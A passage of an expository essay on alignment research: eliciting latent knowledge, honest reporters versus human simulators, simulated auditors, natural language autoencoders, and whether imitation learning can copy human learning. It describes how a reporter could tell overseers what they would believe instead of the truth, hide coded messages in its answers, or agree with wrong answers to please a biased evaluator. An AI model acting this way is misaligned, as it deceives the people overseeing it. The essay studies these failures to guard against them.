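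Some instructions also had effects a reader might not predict. After the obvious cheating instructions were gone, a prompt could still contain advice to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. A person judging Prior(Z) might well approve such advice because it looks like a harmless sentence about style. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports more generally that it has been difficult to explain why some prompts work better than others.

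### Notes that only a model can use

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) came closer to Christiano's formula. The researchers told a language model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for the prompt that made 10,000 of these continuations most probable. This search used the second half of Christiano's score, the fit to D, but left out the prior.

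In theory, given enough such data, the original prompt fits it better than any other. To look for that prompt, the researchers first found the best prompt made of arbitrary numbers instead of words, because numbers can be adjusted by gradients. They then asked the model to put it into English. The model proposed one sentence at a time, and the search kept the four drafts that best fit 256 of the examples. The table compares this method, SALVE, with some of the others they tried, over 20 runs with four animals. A lower loss means a better fit.

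| Source of the prompt | Loss | Prompts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 0.410 | Not applicable |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Word substitutions guided by gradients | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Blank prompt | 0.523 | Not applicable |
| Proposals from GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote sensible prompts about completing number sequences, but they fitted worse than an empty prompt, while the substitutions fitted better than one despite being gibberish. Notes can evidently fit well without being readable, which is a practical reason to include Prior(Z) in the score.

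SALVE did less well when the researchers gave the model its preference by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search produced a draft that named the animal but selected a different draft. Hu and colleagues suspect that a single prompt can hold only part of what training on a dataset teaches, so a more general description may fit better than the one we want. They suggest using several prompts for different parts of the data, which would bring back the problem of judging many notes together.

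The sentence about loving cats helps a language model predict the numbers because the same model produced them. A person who knew that a cat-lover had written "417, 882, 305" would be no better at guessing what came next, so the sentence would get no credit under Christiano's scheme. All of these experiments measured how well a language model could use the notes. To test the scheme itself, researchers would have to give the notes to people, such as auditors who had never seen the company's accounts, and measure whether their judgements of next year's invoices improved.

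## Putting a simulated person inside a larger reasoner

With background notes, a person still has to read them and work out what follows. Another option is to let a powerful model study the whole file in its own way and consult a simulated auditor, as a company consults its in-house lawyer. The simulated auditor can't read four million invoices either, so they have to rely on the model's account of the file, and the scheme works only if that account is true.

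### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied this problem in a toy world where an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the first part of a camera's video and a sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a person. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief swap it for a fake and produce a video that looks exactly the same.

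If a predictor gets such a video right, its internal state presumably contains the information that the diamond is gone. So we could attach a reporter, a second model that reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to give answers that match the information in that state.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. If we fix the values of the nodes we can observe, the rules determine the probabilities of all the others, though the calculation may be enormous.

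Suppose the person's net has an arrow from "theft" to "what the camera shows". The person gives theft a 1% chance, and thinks that one thief in a thousand could leave the video looking normal. If it does look normal, the probability of theft is

(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. The predictor's net may have millions of other nodes, including one for a screen that somebody has slipped in front of the lens. With that node, the same normal-looking video could go with a 99% chance of theft.

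The two nets may also divide up the world differently. The person's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. We can still work out the value of the person's node from the predictor's nodes by searching the points for a diamond and checking whether it is inside the vault.

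### Two reporters with the same score

A direct translator uses functions like that search to fill in the person's nodes from the predictor's, and then answers the question from the person's nodes. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. People can label only events they can follow, so training can include the first three of these cases but not the fourth:

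| What happens | What the video shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a photograph crookedly over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless screen | The diamond | Yes | No |

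The reporters give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same loss, no matter how many examples people label. If the labels contain mistakes, such as totals that leave out the sales tax, the human simulator has the lower loss.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both points for agents that perform as well as possible on their training objective. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent will report what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluator's beliefs, provided training doesn't favour some equally good agents over others. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so the problem doesn't come only from translating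 between different nets. The proof doesn't rule out methods that favour one reporter for some reason other than its answers.

A more hopeful result concerns the variety of the easy cases. Suppose the reporter's answer is a weighted sum of two features inside the predictor:

answer = a × (the diamond looks present to a person) + b × (the diamond is present)

In the first three rows of the table the two features are equal, so any weights with a + b = 1 score perfectly. A single labelled case where they differ would determine both weights. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general condition. If the translation between the two sets of concepts is linear, and the cases that people understand vary enough in the model's features, those cases determine the rest.

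Christiano and colleagues considered creating a case in which the features differ by having one person plan a theft that fools the others and then supply the label. If people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, the planner might exploit flaw 9 while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong, but one that reasons as a person would, only more thoroughly, checks all 100 flaws and gets it right. The more thorough reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

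"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers preferring the simpler reporter. A reporter that simulates a person needs a model of everything the person believes, while one that translates what the predictor knows seems to need only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow without limit as the predictor grows, while the model of the person stays the same size, so the simulator could end up simpler. Even imitative generalisation, the search for the best notes, might produce a net that has no node for a diamond.

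### Letting the simulated person do some of the thinking

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, tried to make honest translation useful for prediction itself. Turner's *ELK Proposal*, subtitled "Thinking Via A Human Imitator", works like this:

1. Build a simulation of the person who labels the data, and freeze it so that training can't change it. Turner assumes for simplicity that the simulation is perfect.
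2. The predictor studies the video and the actions for a while, then stops.
3. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the person's nodes.
4. The simulated person thinks for a while and draws further conclusions.
5. A decoder translates the result back, and the predictor finishes its prediction.
6. The encoder translates the predictor's final state into the person's nodes, and a reporter reads off the answers to questions.

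Training adjusts everything except the simulated person, and rewards both accurate videos and correct answers to the labelled questions. If there are n steps of thinking and the person's share is p, the predictor takes the first n(1 − p)/2 steps, the person takes the next pn, and the predictor takes the rest. With 300 steps and a share of one third, each stage lasts 100 steps. In training, Turner would randomly vary the share and when the hand-off happens. Afterwards the share can be set to zero, so that the predictor gets all the thinking steps and the simulated person only helps to answer questions.

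The encoders in Christiano's compression scheme learned from people's approval of the decoded result. Turner's scheme doesn't need anyone to approve the translation, because the test is supposed to be whether it improves the prediction. The simulated person knows how to reason about thieves and trapdoors, so they should draw useful conclusions if the encoder gives them true beliefs. False beliefs should waste the thinking time spent on them. Suppose a model has noticed the sixty scattered bills just below $10,000 and tells a simulated auditor about them. The auditor infers that the supplier is avoiding the manager's signature and will probably keep the next bill below the limit too, which helps the model predict next month's file.

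### Cheats that Turner could answer

Turner went through several ways for an encoder to score well without translating honestly:

| What the encoder does | Turner's answer |
|---|---|
| Works out what a person would believe from the video, and plants that belief | The person's thinking adds nothing, so predictions get worse |
| Translates honestly midway, but simulates a person at the end | Random hand-off times keep the encoder from telling which stage it is in |
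| Plants the right answer for the reporter, along with beliefs that turn into something useful if the person keeps thinking | Let the person think for a random number of steps before the reporter looks |
| Translates honestly only when a person could follow the events | Training seems unlikely to find this, though it may count as a counterexample |

The first answer doesn't cover the case where the predictor can already get every training video exactly right without help, because wasting the person's time then carries no penalty. Turner would deal with this by sometimes setting the person's share close to 1, so that the person has to do most of the work.

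These answers make a fairly good case that the crude human simulator would lose to an honest encoder. But training compares all the encoders it can find, not just these two.

### Imaginary cameras and a computer in the corner

Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment, suggested an encoder that none of these measures would stop. It calculates what extra cameras in the vault would show and puts those views into the simulated person's mind. Each view matches what a real camera in that position would show. On the training cases, the views give the person all the information they need, so the person's thinking is about as useful as it would be after an honest translation. But a good enough thief can fool the imaginary cameras too, for example by leaving a glass copy of the diamond. The predictor infers that the copy is glass, but the simulated person sees what looks like a diamond from twelve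 angles and reports that the diamond is safe.

Turner accepted this as a definite counterexample. An encoder in an audit could do something similar by showing the simulated auditor every delivery note and signature that a perfect filing system would contain. If the supplier had forged them all, the auditor would have a complete file but would be wrong about what was delivered.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that training might lead the larger reasoner to use the simulated person as a "reservoir", a fixed system whose reactions are useful for computation regardless of what they mean. Turner replied that this would probably happen, and that he had not claimed the honest arrangement was the only one with the lowest loss.

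*ELK prize results* comes from a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, which also published the vault report. It describes a simulated person who comes to believe that a computer in the corner is running a program whose output matters greatly to what happens next. The person then spends their time working out what the program will print. This gives the predictor a calculation it needed, but the person's beliefs have almost no connection with the real room. In an audit, an encoder could get any four numbers compared by printing them as the amounts on imaginary invoices.

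Suppose, with made-up figures, that the predictor takes 200 of 300 steps and makes one unit of progress in each. The person takes the other 100, and makes no progress if the encoder has planted a belief, 0.2 units per step if it has translated honestly, and 0.6 units per step if the person is running a program that the predictor chose. The totals are 200, 220 and 260. Turner's argument is correct that honest translation scores higher than a planted belief, but training would select the case where the person runs the predictor's program.

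Another reader asked whether the simulated person would still be thinking like a human if the encoder needed to convey something far too complex for them. Suppose the person can count only to ten. The encoder might force a number like "eleventy-one" through the person's mind anyway, and the person might produce some sort of result. The same question applies to the auditor. Freezing the simulation keeps the auditor's net unchanged, but the encoder can still put the net into states that no real auditor has ever been in, and nobody knows how it would behave there.

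Someone else answered that the predictor doesn't have to pass everything it knows through the person, who is only an extra resource. That is true for making the prediction, but the reporter reads its answers from the person's nodes, so those nodes must hold at least the verdict and whatever the person needs to reach it.

Turner thought it 90% likely that no simple design free of counterexamples exists.

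### A perfect auditor with the wrong information

Turner assumed a perfect simulation of the person, and the scheme still failed. Suppose the model has found that one supplier sent all sixty bills, but the encoder leaves the simulated auditor believing that they came from sixty different suppliers. The simulated auditor wrongly clears all of them, as the real auditor would if told the same thing.

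Comparing the simulation with the real auditor would not reveal the fault, because the two would agree every time if given the same account of the file. The translation was meant to convey what the model has found, so testing it requires someone who already knows that. We can run such a test on the repeated invoice number but not on the fraud.

The opposite failure occurs when the encoder is faithful but the imitation is bad. The simulated auditor is told about the sixty bills and is unconcerned, whereas the real auditor would have called the police. Here the comparison works, because we can show the real auditor the same description and see that they react differently. Accurate imitation and faithful translation are therefore separate requirements, and the demonstrations used in imitation learning are mainly evidence of accurate imitation.

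### What the prize contest turned up

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and paid $274,000 in total, including honourable mentions. A proposal could win by defeating every counterexample already published, and the results describe a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. False answers can also help, as with the computer in the corner, even though honest ones seem like the natural way to do it. The reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that nobody can check. It might describe events on the dark side of the moon, with each invented detail standing for something the second AI needs.

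Another idea relied on continuity, penalising answers that change suddenly between similar situations. For example, a thief might put up a screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until at the tenth theft it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator would report the first nine thefts and then suddenly report that all is well, whereas the direct translator's answers would hardly change. The penalty works only if similar situations have similar representations in the predictor, and they may not. If the predictor stores sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the representation, even though the sentence now describes a very different world.

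A third approach tests the reporter by changing the predictor's state just enough to alter one answer, rerunning the rest of the computation, and asking a person whether the other answers still make sense together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with their autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the edit back into activations, and added it to the model's own. At a suitable strength, the rhyme changed as intended roughly half the time, so the description had some connection with what the model was doing. In the worst case, though, a reporter could check one fixed part of the predictor for tampering and describe an imaginary world whenever it found a change there.

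Several entrants suggested training on increasingly careful human judgements and hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to simulate a somewhat more careful person, who can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with its level of care might prevent this, but nobody knows what the model will do with a label higher than any in its training data.

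*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested labels of this kind on a small scale. A 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Training often rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, and each prompt described how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. When asked to answer for an evaluator with no such bias, which training had never included, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Six of nine runs worked well and three barely worked. This is encouraging, but an ideal auditor of four million invoices is much harder to imagine than an ideal evaluator of one-digit sums.

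### Do useful descriptions have to be true?

Nobody seems to have built Turner's scheme, but natural language autoencoders provide a partial test of its main assumption. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two encoder-decoder pairs, one first trained on sensible descriptions of text and the other on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Both pairs were then trained to recover a small model's activations from the descriptions.

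At first the pair with false descriptions did far worse, recovering 33% of the variation in the activations against 61%. By the end it recovered 68% against 70%, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The researchers suspect either that a few true details were enough, since the descriptions nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, or that the decoder could learn patterns in the falsehoods. Training for usefulness removed padding much more effectively than falsehood. When the researchers instead added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, it was gone within 100 rounds.

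Turner's simulated person is frozen, so unlike this decoder, they could not learn to read a private code. But Turner's own decoder can still learn, and it needs only informative reactions from the person. The experiment also used one small, dated model.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the usual training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. A training signal that considers all the activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one, kept the gains and slowed the growth in unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague.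 The method also works only for claims that a judge can check against the text, and an auditor needs the descriptions most where no such check exists.

The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from looking for a reporter. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aimed to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts tampering. The center hoped to understand why a model normally does well, and then notice when it does well on an input for a different reason. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the center's researchers describes this approach as "mostly on the back burner" and can't say how it would work.

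The current plan is to watch a network during training, record the structure that forms in it, and use that structure to estimate how often the network would fail badly, without waiting for tests to reveal a failure. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the author considers its most neglected part. In the audit, that definition would have to include what counts as the right verdict on the file.

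## Whether imitation can copy weeks of learning

Turner froze the simulated auditor so that training couldn't change them, but real auditors change as they work. People deal with material that exceeds their working memory by studying it until they form new chunks. After a month at a company, an auditor may see at a glance what took an hour to work out on the first day. If a model is meant to reproduce the judgement the auditor would reach after that month, it has to copy both the auditor on the first day and the month of learning that followed.

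In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't do this in practice. The argument has four premises:

1. When a person learns a difficult subject, the connections in their brain change over a huge number of steps, and the later steps build on the earlier ones.
2. An imitation learner's weights stop changing when its training ends.
3. To imitate somebody's learning after that, the model would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads and writes, to do what changing connections do in the person.
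4. Activations can't reproduce that many steps of a different learning process at any realistic cost.

Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it plays. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict the program's moves over a million rounds of practice. The transformer then produces the next ten million moves with its weights fixed. The original program would have kept improving and found new strategies. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to do so, even if its context window could hold every move.

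Byrnes concedes that an ideal imitator would succeed, because it would consider every possible program and settle on the one that learned Breakout. But nobody could build a computer to run such an imitator, and training a transformer can only find the transformer that comes closest. Byrnes therefore thinks a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory. He thinks it can't imitate Joe's learning during that month, or at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field nobody has written about.

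One reader pointed out that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out models doing eight-hour programming jobs, which involve learning one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this counts as learning only for a human. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such a job by recombining what they knew. By that standard, a model might learn very little from a month at an ordinary company if it had already read about thousands of similar ones. The original argument matters most for a company whose business, or whose fraud, is unlike anything in the training data.

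### A model that has never seen a matrix

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to make the point. Someone trains a language model on text that omits linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer them and develop the subject further.

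The difficulty is that the concepts are explained in terms of one another. A textbook sentence about multiplying a matrix by an elementary matrix to perform a row operation uses three concepts that are new to the reader. A human beginner is just as lost on the first day, but after a few weeks their brain has changed, and they can understand the sentence and use it to understand the next one. Byrnes adds that sending their notes back to themselves on the first day would hardly help, because their earlier self would still have to do the weeks of study. In this view, notes can't substitute for learning, because only someone who has already learned the subject can understand them.

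The model is always in the position of that earlier self. However many notes it writes, its weights are the same when it reads them back.

### Layers, stored activations and notes

The technical dispute is about how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. A transformer passes each token up through a stack of layers. At each layer, it can use the stored activations that the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information never moves down the stack, so if the model works something out at layer 7 while reading the 12th token, it can use that result at layer 8 of the 72nd token but not at layer 4.

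Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model needs 30 layers to work out from a textbook what a matrix is, then 30 more for each of matrix multiplication, determinants and eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning). That makes 120 layers, so a model with 100 runs out of layers before it has worked out what eigenvectors are.

A model can partly get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million layers of computation in sequence. But only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

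Byrnes's strongest reply is that the model's notes are just more text for it to read. It still has only one pass through its layers to understand them well enough to choose the next useful token. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to this model in 100 layers, notes the model writes for itself can't either.

The opposing participant accepted that this conclusion would follow if no such text existed, but doubted that premise. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, perhaps an analogy to something in its training data. Understanding matrices from that explanation might take 20 layers instead of 30, which would leave more layers for determinants. The stored activations for the end of the explanation would hold the new concept in a form the model could look up when processing later tokens, much as it looks up knowledge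 in its weights. The model could write several explanations, notice when one wasn't helping, and try another. This participant thought current models were bad at this and that imitation alone might not teach it, but that reinforcement learning could, though inefficiently.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether a concept that took a long time to work out can then be understood quickly by reading. People's experience suggests that it sometimes can. Historians needed centuries to settle some questions whose answers a student can now understand from one paragraph. But the student usually knows every word in the paragraph, and Byrnes's example assumes that the model doesn't.

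Another reader argued that the problem lies with transformers, not imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out only about D steps of ordinary training within its activations, however long the input, whereas a network that updates a large internal memory after every token has no such limit. Byrnes agreed that a memory of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for a billion changing weights, but he doubted that training would ever produce a network that used its memory this way, or that anyone could afford to run it.

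Tests of existing models give some support to both sides. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that openly available models could form an internal representation of new meanings defined in the context but had trouble using it. Even the best reasoning models of early 2026 couldn't use such meanings reliably. But *CL-bench* (2026) reports that models solved some tasks that depended on invented legal systems, or on laws they had to extract from experimental data. It distinguishes new knowledge from the ability to reason with it, which comes from training. An invented legal system still has courts, contracts and penalties, so it is much easier to explain in familiar terms than an eigenvector.

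Most of what an auditor learns in a month is probably closer to the legal system. "Supplier 812 bills about $9,900" is new, but nobody needs weeks of study to understand it. The auditor's sense of what is normal for the company may be harder to put into words.

### Must a good imitation of a learner learn?

Cole Wyeth, another alignment researcher, had debated this with Byrnes in 2025. Wyeth had proposed a plan for building safe AI by imitating people, partly on the argument that an imitation of a person is unlikely to want to take over the world. Byrnes objected that the AI wouldn't be capable enough for the plan to work, because an imitation doesn't keep learning as a person does. Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

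Byrnes replied that one could say the same of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and turned the disagreement into a test:

1. Train AlphaZero until its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, reaches 2500, about the level of a grandmaster.
2. Train a transformer on the whole record of that improvement.
3. Let the transformer continue the process with its weights fixed, and see whether it reaches 3500.

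A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about 0.3% against them, so the transformer would have to become far better than anything in its training data. Byrnes felt strongly that it wouldn't. Wyeth thought a future imitation learner could do it if it had the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games.

Another participant described how a language model might do something similar in the board game Go. It would write out a position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, then write out the positions that might follow, and use them to correct the first estimates. About 200 such positions would fit in a context window of 200,000 tokens. But the model would also update its weights on the improved estimates, so this wasn't quite the test Byrnes had proposed.

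They also disagreed about what still counts as imitation. Byrnes assumed that if the weights keep changing while the model works, something other than imitation must be changing them. His example was a Pac-Man player that starts by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning by maximising its score and soon stops being kind. An argument that imitations are safe would no longer apply to such a system.

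Wyeth instead had in mind one learning process inside another. The outer process trains the system to match what a person does over a long period, including how the person's behaviour changes as they learn. The inner process runs while the system is in use, and may well change the system's weights. The inner process comes entirely from imitation, because the outer process selected it for learning as the person does. Byrnes then restated this as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches a particular person, and Wyeth accepted that description.

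That seems a fair use of the word "imitation", and it avoids Byrnes's second premise. But it requires a family of learning algorithms that includes something close to human learning, and nobody has such a family. After Byrnes published the March 2026 argument, Wyeth agreed that activations alone probably wouldn't be enough, but leaned towards betting that small changes, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

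Byrnes asked why, if such a system existed, Wyeth wouldn't run a million copies of one person at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth said it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, and it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since nobody has lived that long. The auditor's file raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Many auditors have spent a month at a company, and some have spent nine years, but nobody has spent nine years reading invoices at four a minute.

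### Copying a learner from its history

The best-known attempt to imitate learning is algorithm distillation, from DeepMind. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the entire history of programs that learned tasks by trial and error, from their first clumsy attempts to their best. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that had happened so far:

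L = −(sum over time steps t of log π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ))

Here aₜ is the program's action at step t, oₜ is its observation at that step, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is the ordinary imitation loss, except that the input includes a history long enough to show the program improving, so to predict well, the transformer has to predict that the program will do slightly better next time.

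In one task, the agent starts in the middle of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and gets a reward when it reaches a goal it can't see. In another, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The researchers collected 2,000 learning histories for these rooms and 4,000 for a maze that the agent saw as images.

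With its weights fixed, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next in every task. An otherwise identical transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore in most tasks. To become nearly optimal, the first transformer needed a context long enough to cover two to four attempts. When the researchers started it with a half-trained program's record, it improved on that program's performance, while the transformer trained on expert play only maintained it.

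The most striking result came from a choice between ten levers. The rewards were usually on odd-numbered levers in training and on even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer still learned which lever to pull nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it must have learned more than "try the odd levers". But that algorithm keeps only an average reward and a count for each lever, and tracking those twenty numbers in activations is far easier than tracking the changes in a brain as a person learns.

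Byrnes thinks that this line of research confuses learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn from a teacher. Suppose a friend takes twenty tries to beat a boss in a video game, mostly because its weak point is hard to find. If you watch and then beat the boss in two tries, you have learned about that boss rather than how to learn. Similarly, a transformer that has seen thousands of searches of the same dark room could learn a good way to search it. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer often learned faster than its teachers, but the teachers ended up slightly better.

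Byrnes proposed ending the recorded history well before the teacher stops improving, then checking whether the student does better than anything it saw. Laskin and colleagues ran their teachers to convergence, so their experiment couldn't test this. One commenter thought a graph of a later system showed a student overtaking its teacher, but withdrew the claim after realising that the student had probably trained on more of the teacher's history than the graph displayed.

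The same commenter cited better evidence that learning can transfer to new tasks. OmniRL trained on many randomly generated problems and then adapted to standard test problems it had never seen, though it didn't beat good agents trained specifically for each one. On a much smaller scale, another reader trained a network to imitate 50 steps of a lever-pulling algorithm and found that the network was still learning at step 100. These results suggest that imitation can copy some simple ways of learning and extend them a little.

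Someone could use the same method on auditors by recording what many of them say about invoices on each day of their first month at a company. They would then train a model to predict each judgement from everything the auditor had read so far, and the model could start reading the records of a new company. An auditor who reads four invoices a minute covers 38,400 in a month of 160 working hours, and would need about 109 months for the large file. Even if the model copied the first month perfectly, we would rely on it to extend the auditor's learning to more than a hundred times the length of any demonstration.

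### Models with a gap in their education

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment as Byrnes describes it, but several teams have trained models that lack some part of modern knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest of these models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed models of this kind a few short Python programs and asked them to write others. They compared each one with a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

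The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either a single line long or small changes to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that moved every letter of a message five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that moves them back. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, but it is still a very long way from learning a subject and adding to it.

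The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model. Its modern counterpart already knew how to program, because the web contains a lot of code. Scanning errors also make old text hard to learn from. In one experiment, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie answered 55.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model less than a third of its size answered 77.4%. A stronger model might have learned more from the same examples.

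Keeping the future out of the training data is difficult. Talkie correctly named the president of the United States in 1936, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a later introduction. Luo and colleagues built a model with a cutoff of 1913 and took more precautions, such as removing modern library stamps and training it to answer questions using only words from the old documents. They don't claim to have removed every trace of later information. A success could be meaningless if it came from such leaks, though they don't explain a failure.

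*LittleLearner* (2026), a model with 5 billion parameters, is closer to the thought experiment. Its training data covered only what American children learn by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven. The researchers wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and gave them to the model as examples, which helped modestly with problems at its own level and not at all with more advanced ones. Written explanations made no difference either.

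This is what Byrnes would predict, but it isn't strong evidence for the argument. The explanations didn't change the model's answers at all, so the model may have been too weak to learn from a textbook on any subject. A better test would first show that a model can learn an unfamiliar but easy topic from a textbook, then give it a topic whose concepts depend on one another.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic that never included the number zero, then tested them on problems that required it. The models had difficulty with these problems, but less if they had first been trained on ordinary language. They used the 2019 design of GPT-2, so their difficulty is weak evidence about larger models. But the benefit of language suggests that a concept missing from one part of the training data may be easier to reach if the rest is rich enough. For instance, a model that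 had never seen a zero in arithmetic could still have read about empty boxes.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Its model was trained only on artificial sequences produced by generic mathematical processes, so everything it learned about natural language came from the text in its context window. Fixed weights can therefore support learning about a domain completely absent from the training data, which Laskin and colleagues' dark rooms could not show. But picking up the patterns of a language is easier than answering hard questions about eigenvectors, and the experiment doesn't show how far a model could build on what it had learned.

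### Writing the lesson into the weights

If the problem is that the model's weights don't change, the obvious solution is to keep training the model on whatever it reads, but this is slow and can damage what it already knows. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI released a faster method called Doc-to-LoRA. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and immediately produce the changes to the first model's weights that longer training would have made.

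The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a compact correction to a table of weights W:

W′ = W + B × A

B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

After the update, the model no longer has to keep the document in its context window. Someone could also apply the method repeatedly, so that the model reads the first chapter of a textbook, changes its weights, and starts the second chapter with the new weights. This would partly answer the objection about layers, because when the model reached eigenvectors it could use the concept of a matrix without having to work it out first. But the hypernetwork also has a limited number of layers, and it would have to understand the first chapter well enough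 to write a useful correction. One reader noted that current adapters are probably too small to hold a new field, though larger ones are possible. Byrnes did not accept Doc-to-LoRA as the kind of learning the argument was about.

A model that learned well in this way still might not learn as an auditor does. After a month with the company's records, an auditor might distrust round numbers because of one memorable fraud, while the model might have learned how common they really are and not flag them. The model could well be the better judge, but we couldn't use its judgement as evidence of what the auditor would have concluded. To give us that evidence, the hypernetwork would have to learn from records of how auditors' judgements change, as Wyeth's outer process would, instead of from whatever makes the model better at using a document.

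### New constructions in mathematics

Byrnes also claims more generally that language models are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have made the leap from experience to those assumptions.

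Early attempts to test this with old text mostly support the sceptics. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations and thought experiments that led to modern physics. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. Most of the time it produced plausible physical language without any sign of understanding. But the model was small, and inventing quantum theory is much harder than learning it from a textbook.

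Mathematics provides evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Mullainathan added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

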